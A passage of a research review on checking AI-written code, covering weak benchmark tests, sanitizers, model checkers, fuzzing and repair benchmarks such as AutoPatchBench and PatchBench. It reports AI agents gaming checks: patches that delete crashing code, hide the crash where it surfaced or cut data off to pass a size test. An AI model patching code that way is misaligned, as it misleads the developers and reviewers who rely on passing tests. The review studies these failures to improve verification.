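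The researchers also examined the 140 wrong patches that got through. In 53 cases, the test checked only that an exception had disappeared, so any patch that suppressed the exception passed. In 51, the issue didn't fully describe the correct behaviour, and in 36 the developers' patch did more than the issue described. A patch counted as correct only if it passed the benchmark's tests and behaved like the developers' patch, so some of those last 36 may have done everything the issue described.

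### Current agents

The best of the three systems that Wang and colleagues studied solved 62% of SWE-bench Verified. Current agents solve far more, but their accepted patches still contain errors. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues used a system called TestJack to test patches by recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6.

In TestJack, one AI agent breaks the task description into separate requirements, checks the AI patch against each, and writes a test for any that the patch seems to violate. The test must fail on the AI patch and pass on the reference patch. Another agent then compares the test with the description alone, and rejects it if it checks for anything the description doesn't require. The requirements therefore come from the description, and the reference patch is used only to confirm the expected result.

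| Benchmark | Accepted patches | Found wrong | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| All five benchmarks | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6%, 33.2% |

SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and the makers of DeepSWE wrote its tasks and tests from scratch to avoid weak tests.

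One of the faulty patches let a programming language assign values to a list in reverse order. It wrote each value into the list before reading the next, which works unless the list is being assigned to itself. Reversing 1, 2, 3 this way gives 1, 2, 1. Another patch had to produce compressed data smaller than a given file. It met the size limit by cutting off the end of the data, which made the result impossible to decompress. The benchmark's test checked only the size, but a round-trip test would have caught the error.

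The totals depend heavily on how AI agents interpret the task descriptions. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues tried a reduced version of TestJack, which audits a few patches and reuses the resulting tests on the others. It rejected 1,863 patches and the full version rejected 1,265, but both versions rejected only about 916 of the same patches. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

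When a requirement is only implied and more than half of the models fail to meet it, TestJack attributes the failure to the description, not the patch. This rule is of little use for SWE-bench Verified and Pro, where every patch came from the same model.

Stricter tests can also reject good patches. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a system that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. When its developers inspected the new tests, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference patch, and they revised or removed those tests. In another study in the audit, the best AI-written tests reproduced the reported bug on 59% of tasks, but just 9% of tasks had tests that also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong.

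### What became of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Another task's description covers only one of three bugs that the developers fixed together, but the tests check all three.

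OpenAI chose the audited tasks from those that a strong model often failed, so they were unusually likely to have flaws. But even if the other 362 tasks had none, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce the developers' patch or the task description for some tasks, evidently from their training data. This may be one reason why TestJack refuted so few patches on SWE-bench Verified, since a model that has memorized the developers' patch will tend to match it even in behavior that no test checks. The larger changes required by SWE-bench Pro could also explain the difference.

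Epoch AI, a research institute that independently runs the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. According to The Decoder, the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI patches they reviewed that had passed the benchmark. Some of the rejected patches had poor code quality, which tests don't measure, but others didn't fix the bug. After adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human patches, METR put their approval rate for AI patches about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

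OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but TestJack's results suggest that SWE-bench Pro's tests also miss many errors. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including any hidden requirements that its tests assume. Some newer benchmarks have their tests checked before release. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), nearly half of the 100 tasks come with control patches, which the grader has to classify correctly. Some of these patches are valid alternatives to the reference patch, and others are lazy or deliberately deceptive.

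## Sanitizers on AI-generated C++ programs

Sanitizers don't need a reference program or a property to check against, because the C and C++ standards forbid the errors they detect. Anyone can recompile an AI-written program with a sanitizer and rerun the tests it has passed. The rerun finds new errors only if the test inputs trigger errors that the sanitizer can detect.

### How AddressSanitizer works

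AddressSanitizer tracks which bytes of memory the program may currently use. It stores this record in a reserved area called shadow memory, where one byte describes eight bytes of the program's memory. Serebryany and colleagues explain that one byte is enough because memory blocks start at addresses that are multiples of eight, so the usable bytes in a group of eight always come first.

| Shadow byte | What the program may use |
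|---|---|
| 0 | All eight bytes |
| 1 to 7 | That many bytes, counted from the first |
| Negative | None of them |

To find the shadow byte for an address, the inserted code divides the address by 8, drops any remainder and adds a fixed offset. On a typical 32-bit Linux system, the offset in the original version was 2^29, or 536,870,912. Suppose the C version of the run-length encoder reserves three bytes at address 2,000,000,000, enough for "ab" and its closing zero. The shadow byte is then at

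2,000,000,000 / 8 + 536,870,912 = 786,870,912

and holds the value 3. The encoder writes "1a1b" one byte at a time. Before each write, the inserted code takes the position of the byte within its group, counting from 0, and adds the size of the write. If the sum is greater than the value in the shadow byte, it reports an error. The third write gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is allowed. The fourth gives 3 + 1 = 4, and the program stops.

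Without guard zones around each block, bytes written past the end of one block could land in the next, where the program is allowed to write. *Tech-ASan* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a zone as 16 to 2,048 bytes, depending on the size of the block. When the program frees a block, AddressSanitizer marks all of it as forbidden and holds it in a 256-megabyte queue before letting the program reuse the memory. If the program uses the freed block while it is in the queue, AddressSanitizer reports the error instead of letting the program read or damage newer data.

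Serebryany and colleagues give examples of errors that AddressSanitizer misses. A write to position 500 of a 100-byte array may jump over the guard zone and land in another block, which the shadow memory marks as usable. A freed block leaves the queue once the program has freed enough other memory, and a late access to it may then hit a new block. AddressSanitizer also misses an overflow from one field of a data structure into the next, because both fields belong to the same block.

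False alarms are much rarer. LLVM's AddressSanitizer documentation warns of them mainly for containers such as C++'s `vector`, when only part of a program has been compiled with the sanitizer. The sanitizer's main drawback is its memory use, which rose to 3.33 times the normal amount in measurements reported in *PTSan* (2026).

### Undefined arithmetic and uninitialized memory

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, or UBSan, has the compiler insert a check before each operation that could be undefined. For the addition of two signed 32-bit integers, the check has the same effect as this code:

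```c
if ((b > 0 && a > INT_MAX - b) ||
    (b < 0 && a < INT_MIN - b))
    report_overflow(a, b);
c = a + b;
```

INT_MAX and INT_MIN are the largest and smallest values a 32-bit `int` can hold, 2,147,483,647 and −2,147,483,648. The compiler can often use a faster test for overflow. MaskRay's *All about UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* shows that for `a * 2` the compiler only has to check that `a` lies between −2^30 and 2^30 − 1.

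Unlike AddressSanitizer, UBSan by default usually lets the program continue after printing a report. When MaskRay's example program doubles 1,073,741,824, UBSan reports an overflow, but the program still prints −2,147,483,648. A harness that checks only for crashes would miss the report, so MaskRay recommends making UBSan errors fatal when fuzzing.

UBSan doesn't report results that are wrong but well defined. Unsigned integers wrap around by definition, so subtracting 1 from the size of an empty `vector` gives 2^64 − 1 on a 64-bit system, and the default checks report nothing. According to LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, an optional check covers unsigned overflow, but it can flag intentional wrapping, which some common code relies on. Neither sanitizer would report the run-length encoder's digit fault, because it breaks no rule of the language.

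Both also miss the use of memory that the program has reserved but not yet given a value. A program that adds up a list without first setting the total to zero will still give the right answer whenever that memory happens to contain zero. LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* describes a third sanitizer that tracks values read from such memory and reports an error when, for example, one of them decides which branch the program takes. This sanitizer typically makes programs three times slower. It may also raise false alarms unless every library the program uses is compiled with it.

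All three sanitizers can only detect errors that occur when the program runs, so none of them reports a division by zero in a branch that no test enters. A fuzzer can supply more inputs, and researchers have used fuzzers this way to test AI repairs of memory bugs. Sanitizers also help in differential testing of AI translations from C to Rust. They identify inputs that cause undefined behaviour in the original C program, where its output can't be used to check the Rust version.

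### AI and human solutions to the same contest tasks

A count of sanitizer reports on AI-written code means little without a similar count for human code. Ruohonen and Sierszecki (2026), in *Undefined Behavior in C and C++*, compiled a Linux desktop with UBSan and carried out 59 ordinary tasks, such as watching a video. They collected nearly 11,000 distinct warnings from 32 programs and libraries, and logging in alone produced more than 500.

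*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human solutions to the same programming-contest tasks. Its benchmark, VulBench-CPP, contains 8,918 C++ programs for 851 tasks. Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 Coder (32 billion) and LLaMA 3.3 (70 billion) wrote 7,223 of the programs, with up to three attempts per model at each task. These models are much weaker than current frontier models. People wrote the other 1,695 programs, at most two per task, and the contests had accepted all of them.

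The researchers ran the programs on the tasks' public tests, first normally and then with AddressSanitizer and UBSan. They also used two static analysers, cppcheck and clang-tidy, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code, and ESBMC, a bounded model checker. ESBMC translates a program into a logical formula that has a solution if some input causes an error, then searches for one.

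| Result | AI programs | Human programs |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 91.1% | 98.2% |
| Flagged by cppcheck | 38.3% | 45.1% |
| Flagged by clang-tidy | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Flagged by sanitizers, of those that compiled | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Flagged by ESBMC, of those it could decide | 56.9% | 60.1% |

Only the sanitizers flagged AI programs more often than human-written ones. Most of cppcheck's warnings concern code quality, such as a value that is stored but never used, and longer programs trigger more of them. Static analysis alone would have given no reason to trust the AI code less.

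The sanitizer rates in the table are low partly because 291 of the tasks had no public tests, so the sanitizers could not flag their programs. Among programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 15.5% of the AI programs and 4.3% of the human ones. Signed integer overflow was about eight times as common in the AI programs as in the human ones, and running past the end of an allocated block was about ten times as common. Reading outside an array was more common in the human programs.

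### Adjusting for shared tasks and pass rates

AI programs written for the same task can fail for the same reason, so they are not independent evidence. For example, if a task involves very large numbers, all nine AI programs for it may overflow. Mahmud and colleagues therefore used a regression that groups the programs by task, which gives nine related failures less weight than nine unrelated ones.

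The regression also controls for how many tests each program passed. Only 19% of the AI programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human ones, and programs that fail tests are more likely to contain memory errors. Without this control, the sanitizer rates would partly measure how often each group got the task wrong.

The odds of being flagged are the number of flagged programs divided by the number not flagged. Among programs that ran a test, the odds were 614 to 3,353 for AI programs and 43 to 952 for human ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.1. After the adjustments, the ratio falls to 2.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.52 to 3.03. The researchers also repeated the analysis 200 times with only two randomly chosen AI programs per task, and the ratio was significantly above 1 every time.

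Adjusting for pass rate may remove too much. An overflow can make a program fail a test, so comparing only programs with similar pass rates hides some of that harm. The adjusted ratio therefore applies only to programs that do equally well on the tests, and is not a better estimate of how often the models' code contains such errors.

### Programs that passed every test

People usually discard code that fails its tests, so the programs that passed matter most here. Among these, the sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 by AI and 27 of 748 by people. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for programs that failed at least one test:

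| Test result | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 14 of 764 (1.8%) | 27 of 748 (3.6%) |
| Failed at least one | 600 of 3,203 (18.7%) | 16 of 247 (6.5%) |

The order reverses because the tests removed four-fifths of the AI programs but only a quarter of the human ones. The remaining AI programs probably came mostly from easier tasks, which need simpler code and give fewer opportunities for memory errors. The human programs that passed probably included many more solutions to hard tasks.

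The results therefore don't show that the models write safer code than people when they get a task right. The difference is also small enough that it could be due to chance, since a simple significance test gives p ≈ 0.03 even without allowing for shared tasks. But the adjusted odds ratio of 2.15 doesn't describe these programs either, because it combines programs with every pass rate, and the table shows that the difference between AI and human code depends heavily on whether the programs passed.

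Of the 614 AI programs that the sanitizers flagged, 600 had already failed a test. Adding sanitizers to the existing tests would have rejected only 14 more programs, about one in 55 of those that passed.

That figure is a minimum, because the sanitizers were run only on inputs for which these programs had already given the right answer. They could catch an error that didn't affect the output, such as reading one element too many and then ignoring it, but not an overflow that needed a larger number than any in the tests.

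The tests may have failed some correct programs. A quarter of the human solutions failed at least one test, although the contests had accepted all of them. Some contest tasks have several correct answers, and a harness that accepts only one output would reject the others. If that happened here, the second row of the table also includes some correct AI programs.

### An overflow that the model checker missed

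Mahmud and colleagues print part of a program that Gemma wrote for a task called Divisor Subtraction:

```cpp
long long n;
cin >> n;
int count = 0;
while (n != 0) {
    long long d = -1;
    for (long long i = 2; i * i <= n; ++i)
        if (n % i == 0) { d = i; break; }
    if (d == -1) d = n;
    n -= d;
    count++;
}
cout << count << endl;
```

The program repeatedly subtracts from `n` its smallest divisor greater than 1 and counts the subtractions. For an even number, that divisor is always 2, so 10,000,000,000 takes five billion subtractions. But `count` is a signed 32-bit integer and can't go above 2,147,483,647. If it wraps around to its smallest value and keeps increasing, as it usually would, the program prints 705,032,704.

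UBSan reported the overflow on three of the task's eight test inputs. An example test with such an input should also catch the fault, because the program's answer is wrong. But UBSan needs no expected output, and it reports the line where the error occurs.

ESBMC found no errors in this program. It follows each loop for a limited number of rounds to keep its formula finite, and the researchers had set that limit to 10, so `count` stayed far below its own limit. They had also configured ESBMC not to report loops that it left unfinished. Its verdict of "success" therefore meant only that no error occurs within ten rounds.

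Raising the limit does not solve the problem, since this fault occurs only after more than two billion rounds. When the researchers doubled both the limit and the time allowed in a separate run on the unedited programs, ESBMC found fewer violations, 832 instead of 1,103, and reached a verdict on fewer programs.

### An overflow that only the model checker found

Another of Gemma's programs, for a task called Bear and Raspberry, contains these lines:

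```cpp
int n, c;
cin >> n >> c;
vector<int> x(n);
for (int i = 0; i < n; ++i) cin >> x[i];
for (int d = 0; d < n - 1; ++d) {
    long long profit = x[d] - x[d+1] - c;
```

ESBMC reported that `n - 1` overflows if `n` is −2,147,483,648, the smallest 32-bit signed integer. No public test uses that value, so the sanitizers reported nothing. But `n` is the length of a list, and the task does not allow a negative length. ESBMC assumes that a program may receive any input its variables can hold, even input the task rules out.

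Even with the forbidden input, an ordinary run should never reach the subtraction, because the third line would try to create a `vector` of negative length. C++ converts that length to an enormous positive one, so the program would stop with an error. ESBMC uses its own models of the standard library, which evidently did not reproduce this behavior.

Integer overflow accounted for 1,261 of the 2,058 programs in which ESBMC reported a violation. Many of these alarms may depend on inputs that the tasks rule out. They would matter more in a program that reads untrusted data, because nothing guarantees the range of its inputs.

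### How little the methods overlap

Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were the same. Mahmud and colleagues measure this overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of programs flagged by both methods by the number flagged by either:

120 / (657 + 1,280 − 120) ≈ 0.07

An index of 1 would mean that the two methods flagged the same programs. The value is low partly because ESBMC reached no verdict on 438 of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged. Most of these failures were timeouts.

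ESBMC and the sanitizers agreed poorly even where ESBMC reached a verdict. Of the programs that had run a test, ESBMC decided 2,162 and flagged 1,280 of those, while the sanitizers flagged 219. Both methods flagged 120 programs, and about 130 would be expected if they had flagged programs independently. A sanitizer was therefore no more likely to find a fault on the test inputs when ESBMC had raised an alarm.

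ESBMC's comparison of AI and human code also depends on which programs the tool could parse. At first it failed to parse 89.9% of the human programs, compared with 22.7% of Gemma's. The main cause was a line that loads the entire standard library. This line appeared in 84.1% of the human programs and none of Gemma's. The researchers replaced it and made two other small edits that did not change what the programs do. ESBMC then reached a verdict on 58.9% of the human programs and about 35% of the AI ones.

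These results cast doubt on earlier studies that seemed to show AI code is worse than human code. FormAI, a 2023 dataset, contains 112,000 C programs written by GPT-3.5, and ESBMC labelled 51.2% of them vulnerable. Its successor, FormAI-v2, contains 331,000 programs from nine models, and at least 62.1% were labelled vulnerable. Neither dataset includes human programs for comparison. In VulBench-CPP, ESBMC flagged human programs at least as often as AI ones, so a high rate of alarms is no evidence that AI code is worse. However, the studies used different settings, and FormAI's programs did not come from contest tasks with fixed input limits.

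One way to check such alarms is to run the program on the input that the solver found. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports 1,055 vulnerabilities in code from seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a solution from the Z3 solver as proof that it could be exploited. The researchers tested seven of these vulnerabilities with AddressSanitizer and confirmed six as real memory errors. Because they chose which seven to test, the result is weak evidence about the other 1,048.

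### Frontier models and coding agents

Studies of stronger models have used a harder test than VulBench-CPP's public examples. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) covers 318 places in 27 C and C++ projects where developers had fixed a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, had found each vulnerability and saved an input that triggered it. The researchers removed the code around each fix and asked a model to fill the gap from a description that did not mention security.

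A completion had to pass the project's unit tests and then run on the saved input without crashing. OSS-Fuzz runs programs with sanitizers, so many silent memory errors count as crashes too. The last column below follows from the other two:

| System | Passed the unit tests | Also survived the saved input | Passing completions that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 36% |
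| OpenHands with o3 | 76.4% | 53.5% | 30% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% | 50.3% | 32% |
| GPT-5 without an agent | 54.1% | 39.3% | 27% |

About a third of the agents' completions that passed the unit tests were therefore vulnerable, compared with 1.8% of the passing AI programs in VulBench-CPP. The agents used much stronger models, so the difference must come largely from the choice of code and inputs. Every gap was at a spot where a human programmer had made a mistake, and every saved input was known to expose that mistake, so the rate for ordinary code is probably much lower. However, one input can expose only some of the possible errors, so a completion that handled the saved input safely may still contain a memory error.

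GPT-5 passed the unit tests far more often when it worked as an agent, but a larger share of its passing completions crashed. As with the C compiler CCC, repeatedly revising the code against the tests probably removed mainly the errors that the tests could expose.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and reported it in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026). Agents filled in missing code in five widely used C and C++ projects, and the researchers ran the completed code on inputs known to trigger the original memory errors. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions. In one, similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check, and in the other that code was less secure.

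On identical tasks, the insecure version lowered the share of secure completions by an average of 35.4 percentage points. The agents often copied the nearby code, including its mistake. These tasks required only that the project compile, so the study doesn't show how many of the vulnerable completions would have passed unit tests.

When the researchers asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the fault in 69.9% of cases on average. Asking for a review may therefore catch many of these errors without the triggering input that a sanitizer needs.

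## AI repairs of memory bugs, tested by further fuzzing

When a fuzzer crashes a program, it saves the input that caused the crash. Developers and many AI repair systems rerun that input to check a repair. A repair can pass this check and still be wrong, so researchers have also tested AI repairs on new inputs, most of which came from fuzzers.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Most current fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they choose new inputs according to which parts of the program earlier inputs have reached. The compiler inserts code to record this, along with the checks of a sanitizer. The fuzzer then repeats a short loop:

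1. It picks an input from a pool, which at first contains a few sample files.
2. It mutates the input, for example by changing a byte, deleting a stretch or adding part of another input.
3. It runs the program on the result.
4. If the program crashes or the sanitizer reports an error, the fuzzer saves the input as a failure.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards it.

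Step 5 lets the fuzzer get past a series of checks one at a time. Suppose the run-length decoder accepts only files that begin with "RLE1" and compares the four characters one by one. A random file passes about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first file that starts with "R", because that file took the program to the second comparison, and later mutates it into one that starts with "RL". If each mutation sets one of four bytes to a random value, the right change to the right file comes up once in 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. The pool grows from one file to four along the way, and the fuzzer picks from it at random, so the whole process takes about

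1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240

tries, which a fast fuzzer can finish in seconds. If the program compares all four characters in a single step, a partial match reaches no new code, and the fuzzer needs a sample file that already starts correctly.

### What one crashing input can't show

Meta (2025) illustrates the repair of a crash with a small C function, which looks like this in simplified form:

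```c
void show(const char *text) {
    char buffer[8];
    strcpy(buffer, text);
    printf("%s\n", buffer);
}
```

The buffer has room for seven characters and the closing zero byte, but `strcpy` copies the whole text however long it is. Suppose the saved input is a text of 12 characters. All four of these repairs stop it from crashing the program:

| Repair | Does any longer text still crash it? | Does it still print "hello"? |
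|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the buffer to 16 bytes | Yes, from 16 characters | Yes |
| Return at once if the text has more than three characters | No | No |
| Delete the copying and the printing | No | No |
| Copy at most seven characters | No | Yes |

Further fuzzing reveals the flaw in the first repair but can't reveal those in the second or third, because a program that wrongly rejects its input or does nothing never crashes. The fourth, Meta's own repair, shortens "automatic" to "automat" without warning. That may be fine for a status message, but a function that handles file names should probably report an error instead.

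### AutoPatchBench

Meta released AutoPatchBench in April 2025 to put AI repairs through stricter checks. It contains 136 bugs in C and C++ programs, each with a crashing input from OSS-Fuzz and the developers' repair. (The documentation of the code, Meta's *Running the AutoPatch Benchmark*, lists 142.) A repair has to pass three stages:

1. The program compiles and no longer crashes on the saved input.
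2. A fuzzer runs the repaired program for ten minutes, with the harness that first found the bug, and finds no crash.
3. On inputs from fuzzing, the program's internal state matches that of the version with the developers' repair.

PatchDiff looked for a test on which two patches give different results, whereas Meta's third stage uses a debugger to compare the values inside the two programs. The AI model and the developers may have changed different functions, so the debugger examines a function further up the call chain, one that leads to both changes, and compares its arguments, local variables and return value. Meta runs each input three times and ignores values that vary between runs.

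Meta tried several models on 113 of the bugs, those with a cause confined to one function. A simple program showed the model the functions named in the crash report and asked it to rewrite one of them. If the result didn't compile or still crashed, the model tried again. For Llama 4 Maverick, security experts also reviewed every patch that survived the fuzzing:

| Check | Patches left | Share of the 113 bugs |
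|---|---|---|
| Saved input no longer crashes | 73 | 64.6% |
| Ten minutes of fuzzing find no crash | 44 | 38.9% |
| State matches the developers' version | 12 | 10.6% |
| Experts judge the repair correct | 5 | 4.4% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 61.1% at the first stage to 5.3% after the third. All the models scored around 60% at the first stage and between 5% and 11% after the third, and the differences between models could be due to chance. The models tested are far weaker than current ones.

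The fuzzer rejected 29 of Llama's 73 patches, probably correctly. Meta had included a bug only if the developers' version survived fuzzing, so a new crash most likely came from the AI patch. But 39 of the 44 surviving patches were also wrong, so passing ten minutes of fuzzing was poor evidence of a correct repair.

The state comparison rejected 32 of those 39 and raised no false alarm on the five correct patches. (Meta calls the seven wrong patches that got through "false positives", but they are missed faults.) Five correct patches are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a check that wrongly rejected 45% of correct patches would still accept five in a row about once in 20 times. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchBench* that two programs can hold different values partway through and still produce the same output, which is a reason to expect false alarms from this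 method.

Some of the seven misses may come from gaps in the comparison. When both versions timed out, Meta counted them as matching. For some bugs, the crashing input never reached the code the developers had changed, so there was nothing to compare.

Meta also describes patches that "cheat" by removing or changing code to prevent the crash without fixing its cause. The model did this more often when it had to try again within the same conversation. It was told only whether the program compiled and whether the saved input still crashed it, and deleting the code that crashes satisfies both checks.

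### A repair in the wrong half of the program

Shen and colleagues describe an AI patch that passes the first of Meta's stages but would fail the later ones if tested with the right inputs. The bug was in mruby, a small implementation of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which an interpreter carries out. Both must use the same convention for passing arguments to a function. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments separately but packs 15 or more into an array.

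Some assignments add two further arguments, one for keyword arguments and one for the value being assigned. The compiler should then start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but one line used 14 as the limit. With exactly 13, the total is

13 + 1 + 1 = 15

and the compiler leaves them unpacked. The interpreter counts 15, expects an array, and treats an ordinary value as the address of one. It then reads memory that it shouldn't, and AddressSanitizer reports the error in the interpreter.

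The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. The AI agent instead made the interpreter check that the value is an array before reading it. The saved input, an assignment to part of a string, no longer causes a crash. But other routines in the interpreter read arguments without the new check, so a similar assignment to part of an array still reads the wrong memory. A fuzzer that generated such an assignment would find this bug.

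The other remaining fault causes no crash. If the first argument is an array, it passes the new check, and the interpreter treats the array's contents as the complete list of arguments. The program continues with the wrong values, and only a check on its results can reveal the mistake.

Agents often repair the code where the crash occurred. Shen and colleagues looked at 92 bugs that developers had fixed outside the functions listed in the crash report. In 64% of these cases, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the crash by changing a listed function. People sometimes hide crashes too. One recorded fix for an overflow in the graphics library Skia only changed how the program interpreted the fuzzer's input, so that the saved file no longer triggered the overflow.

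### Patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help, finding and repairing bugs in C and Java programs. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the organisers tested each patch on every crashing input that any team had found for the bug, as well as on their own inputs. The teams' pooled inputs therefore served the same purpose as a further fuzzing run. The organisers also ran functionality tests, but they didn't compare the patched program's state with that of a reference repair.

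The teams together patched 68% of the 63 planted bugs, according to DARPA. The organisers counted 23% to 100% of a team's patches as accurate, depending on the team. These shares understate how many patches worked, because under the rules a working patch also counted as inaccurate if other patches made it unnecessary.

Only two teams fuzzed programs after patching them. Shellphish fuzzed for five minutes per patch, and all 11 of its counted patches were accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this accuracy partly to the team's strict filtering and partly to which bugs it happened to patch. Team Atlanta, which won, had 37 counted patches, and 84% of them were accurate.

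Zhang and colleagues then measured how many wrong patches pass a simpler set of checks. They gave the 63 bugs to Claude Code and to one of Team Atlanta's repair agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two reviewers read every patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functionality tests. They judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches wrong (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%). One wrong patch, for the image library libavif, gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colour. Another, for the network tool shadowsocks, made part of the code that handles text encoding unreachable.

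Newer models do better on the same bugs. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tests ten combinations of agent and model, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Among the patches that passed the automatic checks, reviewers rejected about 20% from the best combination and about 40% from the worst. Of the 145 wrong patches, 55 changed what the program normally does, 38 treated the symptom and 28 added a check that was too weak, with some patches in more than one group. Further fuzzing might have caught many of the weak checks, but it would probably have missed most of the patches that changed normal behaviour.

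Team Atlanta also had a model choose among patches from several agents without telling it which were correct. Choosing among three usually worked best, and the chosen patches were correct at least as often as the patches from the best single agent in the group. The team suggests that a patch treating only the symptom is easier to recognise next to one that fixes the cause.

### Related crashes and changed output

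PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, tests current agents on 213 bugs in C and C++ programs. The researchers chose bugs that developers had fixed outside the functions listed in the crash report. They also moved each bug into a newer version of its program and rewrote the code around it, because on an older benchmark about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers'. They checked the reference repairs by hand.

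AutoPatchBench fuzzes the repaired program, which can reveal crashes that the patch introduced. PatchBench fuzzes the unrepaired program and collects two sets of inputs that can test any patch. One set crashes the unrepaired program but not the reference version. The other crashes neither, and on these inputs the AI-repaired program must produce the same final output as the reference version. The repaired program must also pass the project's unit tests.

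In ten minutes, the researchers' ordinary fuzzer found a median of four new crashing inputs per bug. Their directed fuzzer, which starts from the saved input and stays close to its path through the program, found 33 in the same time. Coverage guidance steers a fuzzer towards code it hasn't yet run, which may have nothing to do with the repair. AutoPatchBench's ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing therefore probably missed some crashes that a directed fuzzer would have found.

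In the table, Atlantis is Team Atlanta's system from the AI Cyber Challenge, and the last column follows from the others:

| Agent | Saved input no longer crashes | Nor do related inputs | Passes every check | Rejected, of those that stopped the first crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 39% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% | 47% |
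| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 43% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 56% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% | 45% |

The saved input alone would put GPT-5 far ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the full set of checks puts it slightly behind.

Related crashing inputs lowered Codex's score by 15.5 percentage points, and the checks on normal behaviour lowered it by another 22.5. In a patch for the chemistry library RDKit, Codex enlarged one list just before the program overran it, but the same bad values went on to overrun others. Claude Code stopped an overflow in assimp, a library for 3D models, by rewriting a loop with a new counter. No related input crashed the patched library, but it returned the wrong number of faces for a model. Another agent repaired nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that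 extracts information about encrypted connections.

Comparing final output seems to avoid the false alarms that comparing internal state can raise. The researchers reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, and all 18 were wrong. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the bug's cause in place. The rejection rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary bugs, because the researchers chose bugs whose cause was far from the crash.

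A larger budget hardly helped the agents. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per bug lifted Codex from 59.2% to 61.5%. The agents' command for checking patches ran only the saved input, so an agent had little reason to continue once that input stopped causing a crash.

### CodeMender and repairs without a reference

Google DeepMind's CodeMender has to repair new bugs without a developer's fix to compare against. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, report that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes within six months. CodeMender checks its patches with fuzzing, differential testing and solvers that reason about logical formulas. A language model also judges whether the changed code does the same thing as the original. At that stage, human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches each check rejected,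 so nobody can compare CodeMender's error rate with those of the other systems.

The original program is a weaker reference than a correct repair. It handles most ordinary input correctly, but some bugs also produce wrong results without a crash. In mruby, the developers' repair corrects those results, so comparing it with the original program would raise a false alarm. The AI agent's patch would pass the same comparison because it leaves the wrong results unchanged.

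In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz so that a project can receive a patch with the report of a memory bug. Kilian and Ingram (2026) state in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google tests whether each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functionality tests. Team Atlanta's 145 wrong patches had passed the same three checks. Google's engineers also review every patch, which Kilian and Ingram describe as a temporary measure for the beta phase. When that review ends, CodeMender's other automatic checks will have to catch patches that only hide a crash or change what the program does.

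## Rust translations by AI, re-tested against the original C

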